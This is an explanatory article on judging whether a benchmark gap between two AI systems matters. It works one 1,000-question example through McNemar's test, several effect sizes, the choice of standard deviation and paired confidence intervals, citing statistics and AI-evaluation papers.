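# Judging whether a difference between two evaluated AI systems matters: effect sizes, confidence intervals and thresholds of importance

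## What a benchmark gap is and what a significance test says about it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. On many benchmarks, a system's score is the percentage of items it gets right; others give partial credit and average it across items. The gap is the difference between two systems' average scores on the same benchmark. Two systems rarely get exactly the same score.

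A lead on a benchmark may not matter for two reasons. It may be an accident of which items the benchmark contains, and could vanish or reverse on another set. Or it may be real but too small to change what anybody does. Statisticians have methods for both problems, but the significance test, which most researchers learn and report, addresses only the first. AI evaluations often omit even that test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a "highest number is best" mentality, in which developers print the top score in bold and do not necessarily check whether chance could have produced the lead.

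### Why a score would change with other items

Suppose that two language models, A and B, answer the same 1,000 questions, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 630 | 95 | 725 |
| A wrong | 65 | 210 | 275 |
| Total | 695 | 305 | 1,000 |

A scores 72.5%, B scores 69.5%, and the gap is 3.0 percentage points.

The gap of 3.0 is exact for those 1,000 questions. But nearly everyone wants to know how the models would do on questions of that kind in general, and whoever wrote the benchmark could just as well have written another thousand. A would get some of the new ones wrong, B would get others wrong, and both averages would move a bit.

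Miller turns this into mathematics by supposing that the items are a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of possible questions. A model's true score is its average over that whole population, and the benchmark average only estimates it. Miller also splits the score on any one item into two parts:

$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the score the model would average over many attempts at item $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ is the difference between that average and the score it got on this attempt, which arises because language models usually generate text partly at random. So a benchmark score would change with new items and, to some degree, with a second attempt at the same items.

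Benchmark questions aren't actually a random sample, since nobody has a list of all possible questions to draw from and benchmark authors choose items for various reasons. But generalizing beyond those questions requires some assumption like random sampling. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the choice of items adds uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

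### The test on the 160 disagreements

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the true gap between A and B is zero. The p-value is the probability of getting results at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis were true. According to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016), a low p-value means that the data fit badly with the whole set of assumptions behind the calculation, not just the null hypothesis. One of those assumptions is that nobody picked this comparison for display because its p-value was low.

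For right-or-wrong answers from two models on the same items, a common choice is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. The test leaves out the 840 questions on which A and B had the same result, because those favour neither model. That leaves 160 disagreements, 95 of them in A's favour and 65 in B's. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the split should land somewhere near 80 to 80. So how often would 160 tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 95 to 65, in either direction? The standard formula, in the form that Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give it, divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

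$$z = \frac{95 - 65}{\sqrt{95 + 65}} \approx 2.37$$

A standard normal curve has about 1.8% of its area beyond 2.37 in the two directions together, so p ≈ 0.018.

The p-value here depends a good deal on having the item-by-item record. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Meta's Llama, favors McNemar's test because the difficulty of the items cancels out when both models face the same ones. An analyst who had only the two totals, 72.5% and 69.5%, and treated them as coming from separate sets of questions would get a p-value of about 0.14.

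Before seeing the data, the analyst chooses a cut-off for the p-value, called the significance level (α) and usually set at 0.05. A's lead is statistically significant because its p-value, 0.018, is below 0.05. This procedure combines two approaches, as *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) explains. Ronald Fisher used the p-value to gauge the evidence in a single experiment. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a decision rule that would control the error rate over many experiments.

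Such a rule can declare a gap when the true gap is zero. This is a type I error, or false alarm, and α caps how often it happens when there is no gap. The rule can also miss a real gap, which is a type II error. How often it does depends on the size of the gap, so power, the probability that a planned test comes out significant, is always stated for a particular true gap. If A's true lead is 3 points and the models disagree on 16% of questions, a test on 1,000 questions has a power of about 66%. On 200 questions the power is about 18%, so the test would miss the lead roughly four times in five.

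The p-value of 0.018 is an approximation; adding up the exact coin-toss probabilities gives about 0.022. *MameLoshnLM* uses the exact version. Fagerland and colleagues advise against it because it is too cautious and so has lower power. In samples of up to 100 pairs, it raised false alarms less than 4% of the time when the nominal rate was 5%. The approximation sometimes exceeded 5%, but never by more than about 0.4 percentage points. The choice doesn't matter for A and B, since both values are below 0.05. But in one of the medical examples that Fagerland and colleagues rework, with 161 cancer patients, the approximation gives 0.033 and the exact version gives 0.053, so a researcher using a 0.05 threshold would reach opposite conclusions depending on the version.

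### What nobody can read off the 0.018

The p-value does not measure the size of the gap. If a far larger benchmark had 100,000 questions, with A alone right on 8,150 and B alone right on 7,850, the gap would be 0.3 points, a tenth of what it was, yet the formula would again give 2.37 and the p-value would again be 0.018. People tend to guess the missing size. Lytsy and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who had to estimate effects from the label alone associated "significant" with large effects and "non-significant" with negligible ones.

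The p-value of 0.018 is also not the probability that the models are equally good, so it does not imply a 98.2% probability that A is better. It is calculated on the assumption that the models are equally good, so it cannot tell us how likely that assumption is. Suppose a lab tries 1,000 changes to a model, of which 900 do nothing and 100 add 3 points, and tests each change on 1,000 questions as above. About 45 of the useless changes will come out significant, in one direction or the other, and so will about 66 of the useful ones. Around 40% of the lab's significant results are therefore false alarms, even though only 5% of the changes that do nothing come out significant, as the test is designed to ensure.

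This misreading is common. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of more than 15,000 students, researchers and professionals. In one of those studies, only 13.2% of respondents recognized that a significant result neither proves a hypothesis nor makes one probable or improbable.

Calculating the probability that A is better requires a prior, a statement of how plausible gaps of various sizes were before the data came in. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) argues that machine learning should replace significance tests with Bayesian methods, which use priors. It also points out that the usual misreading of a p-value is not always far off. Under a prior that treats gaps of every size as equally plausible, the Bayesian probability that A is not better equals the one-sided p-value. Someone who reads a p-value as a probability has in effect adopted that prior, probably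 without noticing, and for the lab with 900 useless changes that prior would be badly wrong.

Whether a 3-point difference matters depends on facts outside the benchmark, such as the consequences of a wrong answer, B's price and the difficulty of switching. The significance test takes none of these into account, but it is still easy to mistake a significant result for an important one. In one of the studies that Lytsy and colleagues cover, 35.2% of 418 Spanish academic psychologists agreed that a significant result implies an important effect.

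### Effect and amount of data in a single number

The reason why one p-value can go with such different gaps is visible if we rewrite McNemar's formula. Let $g$ be the gap as a fraction, $d$ the share of items on which the models disagree, and $n$ the number of items. Then

$$z = \frac{g}{\sqrt{d}} \times \sqrt{n}$$

The left-hand factor describes the models, and the right-hand factor reflects the number of questions. If the gap is 3 points and the disagreement is 16%, the p-value is about 0.29 with 200 questions, 0.018 with 1,000 and 0.000002 with 4,000.

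Published results show the same thing. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) compares C2C, a method for passing information between language models without text, with a new rival method. One variant of the new method beats C2C by 2.1 points on a benchmark of 1,150 questions, which is not significant, and by 2.6 points on a benchmark of 5,632 questions, where p is below 0.001. The gaps are nearly the same size, but the second benchmark has about five times as many questions.

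Benavoli and colleagues give an example using two older classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. Naive Bayes treats the features of a case as unrelated to each other within a category, and AODE (averaged one-dependence estimator) relaxes that assumption. They split a dataset called hepatitis into ten parts, trained both classifiers on nine parts and tested them on the tenth, and rotated through all ten parts. Repeating this procedure ten times gave 100 differences in accuracy. A significance test on 15 of these differences gives p = 0.077, which is not significant, but the same test on all 100 gives p = 0.048, which is significant. The practical conclusion is the same in both cases. It hardly matters which classifier you use on these data, because the difference between them in the plots stays within one percentage point of zero.

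The 100 results in this example come from overlapping training data, and the version of the t-test that Benavoli and colleagues use corrects for the overlap, which limits how much certainty a researcher can gain by repeating the procedure. Testing on fresh items has no such limit, so an example that used them could be more extreme. Benavoli and colleagues conclude more generally that because no two classifiers have exactly the same accuracy, the null hypothesis is practically always false, and a researcher with enough data can always reject it.

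The risk that a significant gap is too small to matter grows with the number of questions in the benchmark. If two systems disagree on 16% of questions, a gap has to reach about 2.5 points to be significant on 1,000 questions, and few people would call that trivial without knowing more. On 100,000 questions, a gap of about 0.25 points would be significant. On benchmarks with a few hundred questions, the bigger risk is that a gap large enough to matter won't be significant.

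### A non-significant gap is not a tie

If A and B answer only 200 questions, with the same proportions as before, A alone is right on 19 and B alone on 13. The gap is still 3.0 points, but p is now about 0.29. Two hundred questions are too few to tell whether A is better, because a test this small usually misses a 3-point lead even when the lead is real. The high p-value therefore doesn't show that the models are equally good.

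*DRBENCHER* (2026) reports an example of this. The benchmark tests whether AI agents can identify an entity, look up its properties and calculate with them. On 268 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%, with p = 0.243. *DRBENCHER* correctly describes the difference as "not statistically significant", but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the two models perform equally well. GPT-5.2 scored 10.6% on the same questions, and the difference between it and Opus was significant, with p below 0.001. The benchmark can therefore detect large gaps but leaves small ones undecided.

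A high p-value does not even show how uncertain the comparison is. Benavoli and colleagues compare naive Bayes and AODE on two more datasets and get nearly the same p-value on each, 0.622 on audiology and 0.598 on breast-cancer. In the plots, nearly all of the audiology distribution lies within one point of zero, which suggests that the classifiers are interchangeable on that dataset. The breast-cancer distribution is wider and leaves room for a larger difference. Telling such cases apart requires a range of plausible gaps, which a confidence interval provides. Claiming that two models are practically equal also requires a stated limit below which a gap is negligible.

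Treating "significant" and "not significant" as opposite findings also makes studies seem to conflict when they don't. Greenland and colleagues consider two studies of the same real effect, each with 80% power, which most researchers would consider respectable. They calculate a 32% chance that one study will be significant and the other will not. Two teams could therefore evaluate the same pair of models equally well and still report opposite conclusions about a third of the time.

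### The dispute over significance tests

Complaints like these are old, and over the past decade they have divided statisticians. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, Wasserstein and Lazar introduce the American Statistical Association's formal 2016 statement with a point the statistician George Cobb had posted to a discussion forum, that colleges teach p = 0.05 because scientists and journal editors use it, and scientists use it because they learned it in college. Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists the statement's six principles, including that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect or the importance of a result, and that nobody should base a scientific, business or policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold.

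Wasserstein (2019), in an editorial for one of the association's journals, went further. It told readers not to believe that an effect exists just because it was statistically significant, or that it is absent just because it was not, and recommended dropping the phrase "statistically significant". Many people took the editorial for official policy, so the association's president convened a task force, which published the *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* in 2021. The statement held that p-values and significance tests, properly applied and interpreted, "are important tools that should not be abandoned". It added that these tools assess results relative to sampling variation and do not necessarily measure practical significance.

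The two camps agree on that last point. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, review the whole decade and find the resulting consensus narrower than the rhetoric on either side: a threshold can be justified for making a decision, but nobody should equate it with scientific importance. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether people can use a yes-or-no verdict without being misled by it. Lytsy and colleagues collected evidence that favours the critics on this question. In one set of experiments, researchers described the same data differently depending on whether the p-value fell above or below the threshold. In another, 39% of students read a non-significant result as "no effect" when they saw a test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval.

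Defenders of significance tests also have a strong argument, especially in AI, where developers compare models constantly and each comparison is a chance to mistake noise for progress. Somebody who tests twenty pairs of equally good models at the 0.05 level has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Somebody who skips the test and believes the higher number will find a "better" model nearly every time. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such tests, re-analyses a public comparison of many models. It finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard are not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, so the data do not support the full ranking.

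The protection holds only if the analyst sticks to the plan that the p-value assumes. Patra and Jha simulated studies with no real effect, in which a researcher checked the results up to 100 times and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05. In 37.6% of these studies, the researcher got a false positive. A developer who keeps adding questions until the new model's lead becomes significant is doing much the same thing.

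A split as uneven as 95 to 65 between A and B would be unusual if the models were equally good, which is a decent reason to take the lead seriously. The test doesn't show how large the lead is, how certain we can be of its size after 1,000 questions, or what purpose it needs to be large enough for.

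## Measures of how large a difference is

An effect size measures how large a difference is, and its expected value does not grow with the number of items. Simple effect sizes use the benchmark's units, such as percentage points. Standardized effect sizes remove the units, usually by dividing the difference by a standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average.

### Six descriptions of one lead

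Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares of items that A and B get right, $b$ the number that only A gets right and $c$ the number that only B gets right. Six common measures then give these values for the 1,000 questions:

| Measure | Formula | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | $p_A - p_B$ | 72.5% − 69.5% | 3.0 points |
| Relative reduction in errors | $\frac{p_A - p_B}{1 - p_B}$ | 3.0 / 30.5 | 9.8% |
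| Odds ratio | $\frac{p_A/(1-p_A)}{p_B/(1-p_B)}$ | 2.64 / 2.28 | 1.16 |
| Ratio of one-sided wins | $b/c$ | 95 / 65 | 1.46 |
| Cohen's h | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p_A} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_B}$ | 2.038 − 1.971 | 0.066 |
| Paired standardized difference, $d_z$ | mean of the differences / their standard deviation | 0.030 / 0.399 | 0.075 |

The gap is the measure that translates most directly into practical consequences. Someone who sends a million such questions to A instead of B should expect about 30,000 fewer wrong answers.

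The relative reduction divides the gap by B's error rate. Lowering the error rate from B's 30.5% to 27.5% removes about a tenth of the errors. The choice of base matters a lot here, because the same 3 points increase the number of right answers by only 4.3%. Relative figures can also hide the scale of a benefit. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for engineering students, simulates two ways of scheduling jobs on a computer. The better one cuts the average completion time by 63% under light load and 92% under heavy load, but the absolute saving is 6 time units in the first case and 71 in the second.

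The odds of a right answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, and the odds ratio compares these odds for the two models. A value of 1 means no difference. The University of Melbourne's *What is an effect size?* calls this measure standard for outcomes with two values, such as whether a patient is in remission. A is about 4% more likely to be right, but the odds ratio of 1.16 can easily be misread as 16% more likely.

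The ratio of one-sided wins uses only the 160 questions that exactly one model got right. A got 59% of these right. This ratio is further from 1 than the odds ratio because it leaves out the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.

The psychologist Jacob Cohen devised the effect size h to compare two percentages. It uses an arcsine transformation to stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, where a percentage point is harder to gain. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses h to compare how often language models report one of two labels about their own internal state, and gives the standard error of h as $\sqrt{1/n_1 + 1/n_0}$. For two separate samples, the uncertainty therefore depends on the sample sizes but not on the percentages, which makes it easier to plan a study.

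For $d_z$, each question scores 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. These scores have a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.16 - 0.03^2} \approx 0.399$. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives $d_z \approx 0.075$, so A's average lead is about 7.5% of the typical variation between questions.

### The same models on other questions

The six measures don't always change together. The second column below describes two other models that score near the top of the scale. The better model gets 45 questions right that the other misses, and misses 15 that the other gets right. In the third column, A and B answer their original 1,000 questions plus 1,000 easy ones that both get entirely right.

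| Measure | 72.5% against 69.5% | 97% against 94% | A and B with 1,000 easy questions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 3.0 points | 3.0 points | 1.5 points |
| Relative reduction in errors | 9.8% | 50% | 9.8% |
| Odds ratio | 1.16 | 2.06 | 1.13 |
| Ratio of one-sided wins | 1.46 | 3.00 | 1.46 |
| Cohen's h | 0.066 | 0.147 | 0.043 |
| $d_z$ | 0.075 | 0.123 | 0.053 |

Raising accuracy from 94% to 97% halves the errors, and every measure except the 3-point gap itself reflects this. Whether it is a bigger improvement than a 3-point gain at lower accuracy depends on the use. Someone who pays for each wrong answer saves the same amount either way, but someone who already tolerates very few errors may care more about the halving.

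Adding the easy questions halves the gap in percentage points, although neither model has changed. The relative reduction in errors and the ratio of one-sided wins stay the same, because a question that both models answer correctly affects neither measure. A gap in percentage points therefore depends on the mix of questions, and differences in the gap across benchmarks partly reflect the share of easy questions in each.

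### Graded and ranked outputs

Many evaluations score answers on a scale, for example when judges rate essays from 1 to 10. The usual standardized measure is then Cohen's d, the difference between the two means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s_p}, \qquad s_p^2 = \frac{\nu_1 s_1^2 + \nu_2 s_2^2}{\nu_1 + \nu_2}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of those sets, and each $\nu$ is one less than the matching $n$. When the sets are the same size, $s_p^2$ is the average of $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$.

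*Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) calculates d for a made-up dataset in which ten people rate one film and ten others rate another. The average ratings are 8.7 and 7.7, the standard deviations are 0.82 and 0.95, and d is 1.13. The arithmetic would be the same for two AI systems.

In small samples d tends to come out too large. Hedges' correction reduces it:

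$$g = d \times \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2) - 9}\right)$$

For the twenty ratings, g is 1.08. The correction reduces the effect size by less than 0.05% with 1,000 items on each side, but by 20% with three observations on each side.

Cliff's delta uses only the order of the scores, so it also suits rankings. It is the probability that a random score from one system is higher than a random score from the other, minus the probability that it is lower. The film ratings form 100 pairs. The first film has the higher rating in 67 of them and the lower rating in 10, so delta is 0.57. As Krishnamachari points out, outliers have little influence on delta. But delta does not measure the size of the margins, so a system that wins narrowly on most tasks and fails disastrously on a few can still have a high delta.

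The same count gives the probability that one system beats the other. The first film beats the second 78.5% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. If the scores follow normal curves with equal spread, this probability equals $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of $x$. For these films, the formula gives 79%.

For answers scored right or wrong, Cliff's delta equals the difference in accuracy. A's delta over B is 0.03, and its probability of beating B, counting ties as half, is 51.5%. The same difference seems much more impressive when described as 10% fewer errors.

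### What dividing by a standard deviation buys

Standardizing lets researchers compare results that come in different units. Lakens gives the example of two studies that measure the same thing, one on a 7-point scale and the other on a 9-point scale. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, often needs a common scale, and so do researchers planning a new study from older ones. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, adds that psychologists often invent a measure for a single study. Other readers are unfamiliar with its units, so a difference of 4 points means little to them until they know how widely people's scores vary.

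AI evaluation has much the same problem, because it uses accuracies, ratings, response times and dozens of specialized scores. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) observes that researchers in psychology and medicine routinely report effect sizes, while those in machine learning have hardly explored them. For classifiers it proposes Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the distance from chance to perfect performance a model has covered. If each of the 1,000 questions had four options and guessing gave 25%, A would have covered 63.3% of that distance and B 59.3%.

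Kappa puts results on a common scale without using a standard deviation. Baguley (2009), in *Standardized or simple effect size*, mentions another measure that does this, the percentage of the maximum possible score, which turns a rating of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 into 75%. Both are worth trying before dividing by a standard deviation, which makes the result depend on how much the scores vary.

That dependence can reverse a finding. Baguley cites an experiment on how much people slow down when they have to respond to something they have just ignored. Older adults slowed by 86 milliseconds and younger adults by 53, but the older adults' responses varied more, so their standardized effect was smaller (0.58 against 0.83). Random measurement error also shrinks standardized effects. Suppose only 64% of the variance in a judge's ratings of two systems reflects real differences between answers,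 and the rest is random error. The gap between the systems stays the same on average, but a d that would have been 0.50 with perfect ratings falls to 0.40.

### The denominator decides the answer

The film ratings show how much an effect size can depend on which standard deviation is used. If the same ten people had rated both films, an analyst could divide the difference of 1 point by the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two ratings. That is only 0.67, because people who liked one film tended to like the other. Lakens calculates a $d_z$ of 1.50 this way, compared with a d of 1.13 for the same twenty numbers. The choice matters less for A and B. Dividing their gap by the pooled standard deviation of the item scores gives 0.066, and dividing it by the standard deviation of the paired differences gives 0.075.

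Dividing by the variation between runs changes the standardized difference far more. Suppose that a lab runs each finished model on the 1,000 questions several times, and that a model's total varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The standardized difference is now 3.0/0.3 = 10. Both 0.075 and 10 are correct. The first is the lead relative to its variation from question to question, and the second is the lead relative to the variation in a model's total when the lab repeats the test.

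The second figure is hardly an effect size. If the variation between passes comes from random choices made separately on each question, it averages out as the benchmark gets longer. On 4,000 questions the standard deviation would be about 0.15 points, so the same 3-point gap would be 20 standard deviations.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports an extreme case. Twelve language models solved puzzles that involve rearranging a list by swapping neighbouring items. They worked either by reasoning in text alone or with access to a program that solves such puzzles, with three runs per condition. On the harder puzzles, GPT-4o got 28.3% right without the program and 89.7% with it. The standard deviations between runs were 1.8 and 1.2 points, so Cohen's d is about 40.

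Guo and colleagues report d above 30 for all twelve models, although o3-mini's published averages give about 29. They warn that the magnitude "should not be interpreted as a conventional effect size". The three runs used settings meant to remove randomness from the models' answers, so the differences between runs came from remaining irregularities in the servers, not from independent sampling. If we divide GPT-4o's gain by the variation between puzzles instead of the variation between runs, d is about 1.6.

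A gain of 61 points is enormous, so the d of 40 probably misleads nobody. The d for a smaller gain in the same paper is more likely to mislead. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 0.8 points when the prompt encouraged it to reason at greater length. Dividing this gain by the variation between runs gives a d of about 0.46, which is nearly medium by the standards in many textbooks. Dividing it by the variation between puzzles gives about 0.02. Guo and colleagues treat the gain as negligible.

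*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports a similar case. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, from 0.525 to 0.866, with a d of 10.98. The paper attributes the large d partly to the large gain and partly to the model failing in almost the same way every time without examples, which made the denominator of d close to zero. It advises against treating the value as precise.

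The spread between runs also depends on which results are averaged within each run and on how many runs there are. *GlucoPRISM* (2026) trained a model on glucose data several times from different random starting points. The standard deviation between trainings was 1.56 points for a single task and group of patients, but only 0.15 points for the average over all 14 combinations of task and group. The 0.15 came from three trainings, and it rose to 0.53 with six. If a competing model had the same spread and scored 1 point lower, d would be 0.6, 6.7 or 1.9, depending on which of the three standard deviations was the denominator.

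An analyst can also divide the difference by the spread of scores among models. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 problems and found 115 on which small models beat large ones, by 28.4 points on average. Dividing by the spread of accuracy within each size class gives a Cohen's d of 1.34, which Hakim calls very large. But Hakim chose those 115 problems because the small models did better on them, which guaranteed the direction of the effect and accounts for part of its size. Hakim also reports using d to assess statistical significance, but d cannot do this because it does not reflect the amount of data.

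Psychologists encountered this problem decades ago, in experiments where many people respond to many words. Baguley warns against comparing a standardized effect calculated over people with one calculated over words, because they are divided by different standard deviations and so are on different scales. Standardized effects calculated over items and over runs differ in the same way. A standardized effect size can't be interpreted unless we know which standard deviation was used, and a "d = 10" reported without that information in a model comparison deserves suspicion.

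### A gap divided by its standard error

One denominator turns the result into something else entirely. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, and it shrinks as data accumulate. For A and B it is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences divided by the square root of the number of items, so

$$\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{standard error}} = d_z \times \sqrt{n} = 0.075 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 2.4$$

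This value is nearly equal to the 2.37 from McNemar's test, so it is a test statistic. With the same true gap and rate of disagreement, it would be about 24 on 100,000 questions, while $d_z$ would stay at 0.075.

Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, nevertheless call this ratio an effect size. They re-analysed language models trained to find names in text, using 61 datasets in 51 languages. The models were scored on F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of names a model finds with the share of its finds that are correct. With both models trained on all the datasets together, Glot500 beat mBERT by 12.24 points on average, and the ratio was 41.70. When Sälevä and colleagues drew ten datasets at a time instead, the ratio fell to 3.61.

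The ratio fell because each average covered fewer datasets and the standard error now included variation from the choice of datasets, which the first calculation had left out. The drop doesn't mean that the models had become more alike. The ratio also doesn't rank the gaps by size. In the analysis with ten datasets, Glot500's lead of 8.63 points over a version of mBERT trained separately on each dataset had a ratio of 4.14, while the 12.24-point lead had a ratio of only 3.61.

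The resampling is useful because it shows how much a leaderboard average depends on the choice of languages. Sälevä and colleagues say that a distance of about two standard errors from zero roughly corresponds to statistical significance, which is the right way to read their ratio. Only the ratio's name is misleading, since a reader who takes 41.70 for the size of a difference will think that difference is more than ten times as large as one of 3.61.

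### Small, medium and large

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. AI papers repeat these values; *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), for example, lists them as interpretation guidelines. The same cut-offs are customary for Cohen's h.

The values come from Cohen's book on statistical power in the behavioural sciences, whose second edition appeared in 1988. Researchers planning a study had to state what size of effect they were looking for, and often had no idea. Cohen offered the three values as a stopgap. A medium effect was meant to be one that a careful observer could notice with the naked eye. According to Lakens, Cohen considered the values justified only when a finding was so new that the literature had nothing to compare it with. A language model's score on an established benchmark is rarely that new, because dozens of other models have scores on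 the same benchmark.

Ferguson (2009), in *An Effect Size Primer*, points out that Cohen's cut-offs for d and for the correlation coefficient r do not match when one is converted to the other. With two groups of equal size, a large d of 0.8 corresponds to an r of about 0.37, which is only medium on Cohen's scale for correlations.

A makes a tenth fewer errors than B, but h is only 0.066, a third of Cohen's threshold for a small effect, so someone who goes by his labels will dismiss the difference as negligible. A small effect over B would require a score of 78.3%, or 29% fewer errors than B makes. A medium effect would require 89.2% and a large one 96.6%.

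These demands are so high because right-or-wrong scores vary widely. Each question contributes either 0 or 1, so at an accuracy near 70% the standard deviation is about 46 points, however good the benchmark is. That spread mostly reflects differences in difficulty between questions and is unrelated to how serious an error is. Lakens gives a medical example of the same problem, in which an intervention that reliably reduced suicides would matter a great deal even if its d were only 0.1.

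Baguley calls such ready-made labels highly misleading and recommends avoiding them. This seems right for AI evaluations, where the labels are too strict when the denominator is the variation between items and far too lenient when it is the variation between runs, as GPT-4o's 0.8 points showed. The labels remain popular partly because they seem to settle whether a difference matters, and some researchers use them as thresholds of importance.

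### Keeping the original units

Baguley argues that researchers should usually report simple (unstandardized) effect sizes. They don't change when the spread of the scores changes, they are easier to calculate correctly, and they keep units that readers may already understand. Most people can see that a shift of 2 points on a 5-point rating scale is substantial, but a d of 0.25 could be a large shift among very noisy ratings or a small one among very uniform ratings. The American Psychological Association also usually prefers unstandardized measures when the units mean something in practice, as with cigarettes smoked per day.

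Percentage points are a meaningful unit on a benchmark made of real customer questions, because each point corresponds to a known number of customers who get a wrong answer. On a collection of puzzles that nobody needs solved, a gap of 3 points may be no more meaningful than a d of 0.075. Standardizing doesn't help, because it can't add meaning that the original scores lacked. It helps more to compare the gap with others on the same benchmark, such as the gap between two successive versions of a model. Baguley recommends relative comparisons of this kind over judging whether an effect is large in itself.

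Standardized measures are still needed to combine studies whose scales cannot be converted into each other, so The Psychologist relays advice to report both standardized and unstandardized measures, even when the units are familiar. Baguley objects that readers tend to assume standardized numbers are automatically comparable, and would prefer authors to publish enough basic figures for others to calculate whatever they need.

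For a headline result, Krishnamachari recommends reporting the absolute difference first, then the relative difference where it helps, a confidence interval, the conditions under which the result holds and, last and most briefly, the test. For A and B, that means first reporting that A scored 3.0 points higher, 72.5% against 69.5%, and then that it made about 10% fewer errors. The report should also include the four counts, 630, 95, 65 and 210, because readers can calculate all six measures from them but cannot calculate the ratio of one-sided wins or $d_z$ from the two totals alone.

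## Confidence intervals for a gap measured on a set of items

A's lead of 3.0 points is an estimate, and a different set of 1,000 questions would have produced a somewhat different number. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of values for the gap. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the main difficulty is finding the right standard error.

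### From one score to a gap

The standard error of one model's score is the standard deviation of its item scores, $s$, divided by the square root of the number of items. For right-or-wrong items, $s$ depends only on the accuracy $p$:

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives a standard error of 1.41 points for A and 1.46 for B. By the central limit theorem, an average over many independent items follows a nearly normal curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. A's interval is therefore 72.5% plus or minus 1.96 × 1.41 points. The version with $p(1-p)$ works only for right-or-wrong items, since partial-credit scores vary less. Miller notes that Meta's technical report on its Llama 3 models used this version for every benchmark, which made the intervals for partial-credit scores too wide.

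If the two models answered different questions, or if only their totals are available, the standard error of the gap combines the two separate ones:

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2} = \sqrt{1.41^2 + 1.46^2} \approx 2.03$$

When both models answered the same questions, an analyst can do better by taking the difference on each question first. With $b$ questions that only A got right and $c$ that only B got right, the standard error of the average difference is

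$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{160 - 0.9}}{1000} \approx 1.26 \text{ points}$$

| Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A's score, 72.5% | 1.41 | 69.7% to 75.3% |
| B's score, 69.5% | 1.46 | 66.6% to 72.4% |
| Gap of 3.0 points, unpaired | 2.03 | −1.0 to 7.0 |
| Gap of 3.0 points, paired | 1.26 | 0.5 to 5.5 |

The unpaired interval includes zero and the paired one doesn't, although the models and answers are the same.

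Pairing helps because the two models find the same questions hard. If their successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 412 of the 1,000 questions, but they disagree on only 160. A benchmark that happens to contain many hard questions therefore lowers both scores and leaves the gap much as it was. The unpaired formula ignores this and treats A's bad luck and B's bad luck as separate events. Miller gives a version of the paired formula that makes the saving visible:

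$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the models' item scores, which is 0.61 for A and B. When the two models' standard errors are about equal, pairing reduces the variance of the gap (the square of its standard error) by a fraction $r$. In an example with a correlation of 0.5, Miller gives the reduction as a third, but the formula gives a half. To get an interval as narrow as 0.5 to 5.5 from separate sets of questions, each model would have to answer about 2,600 questions.

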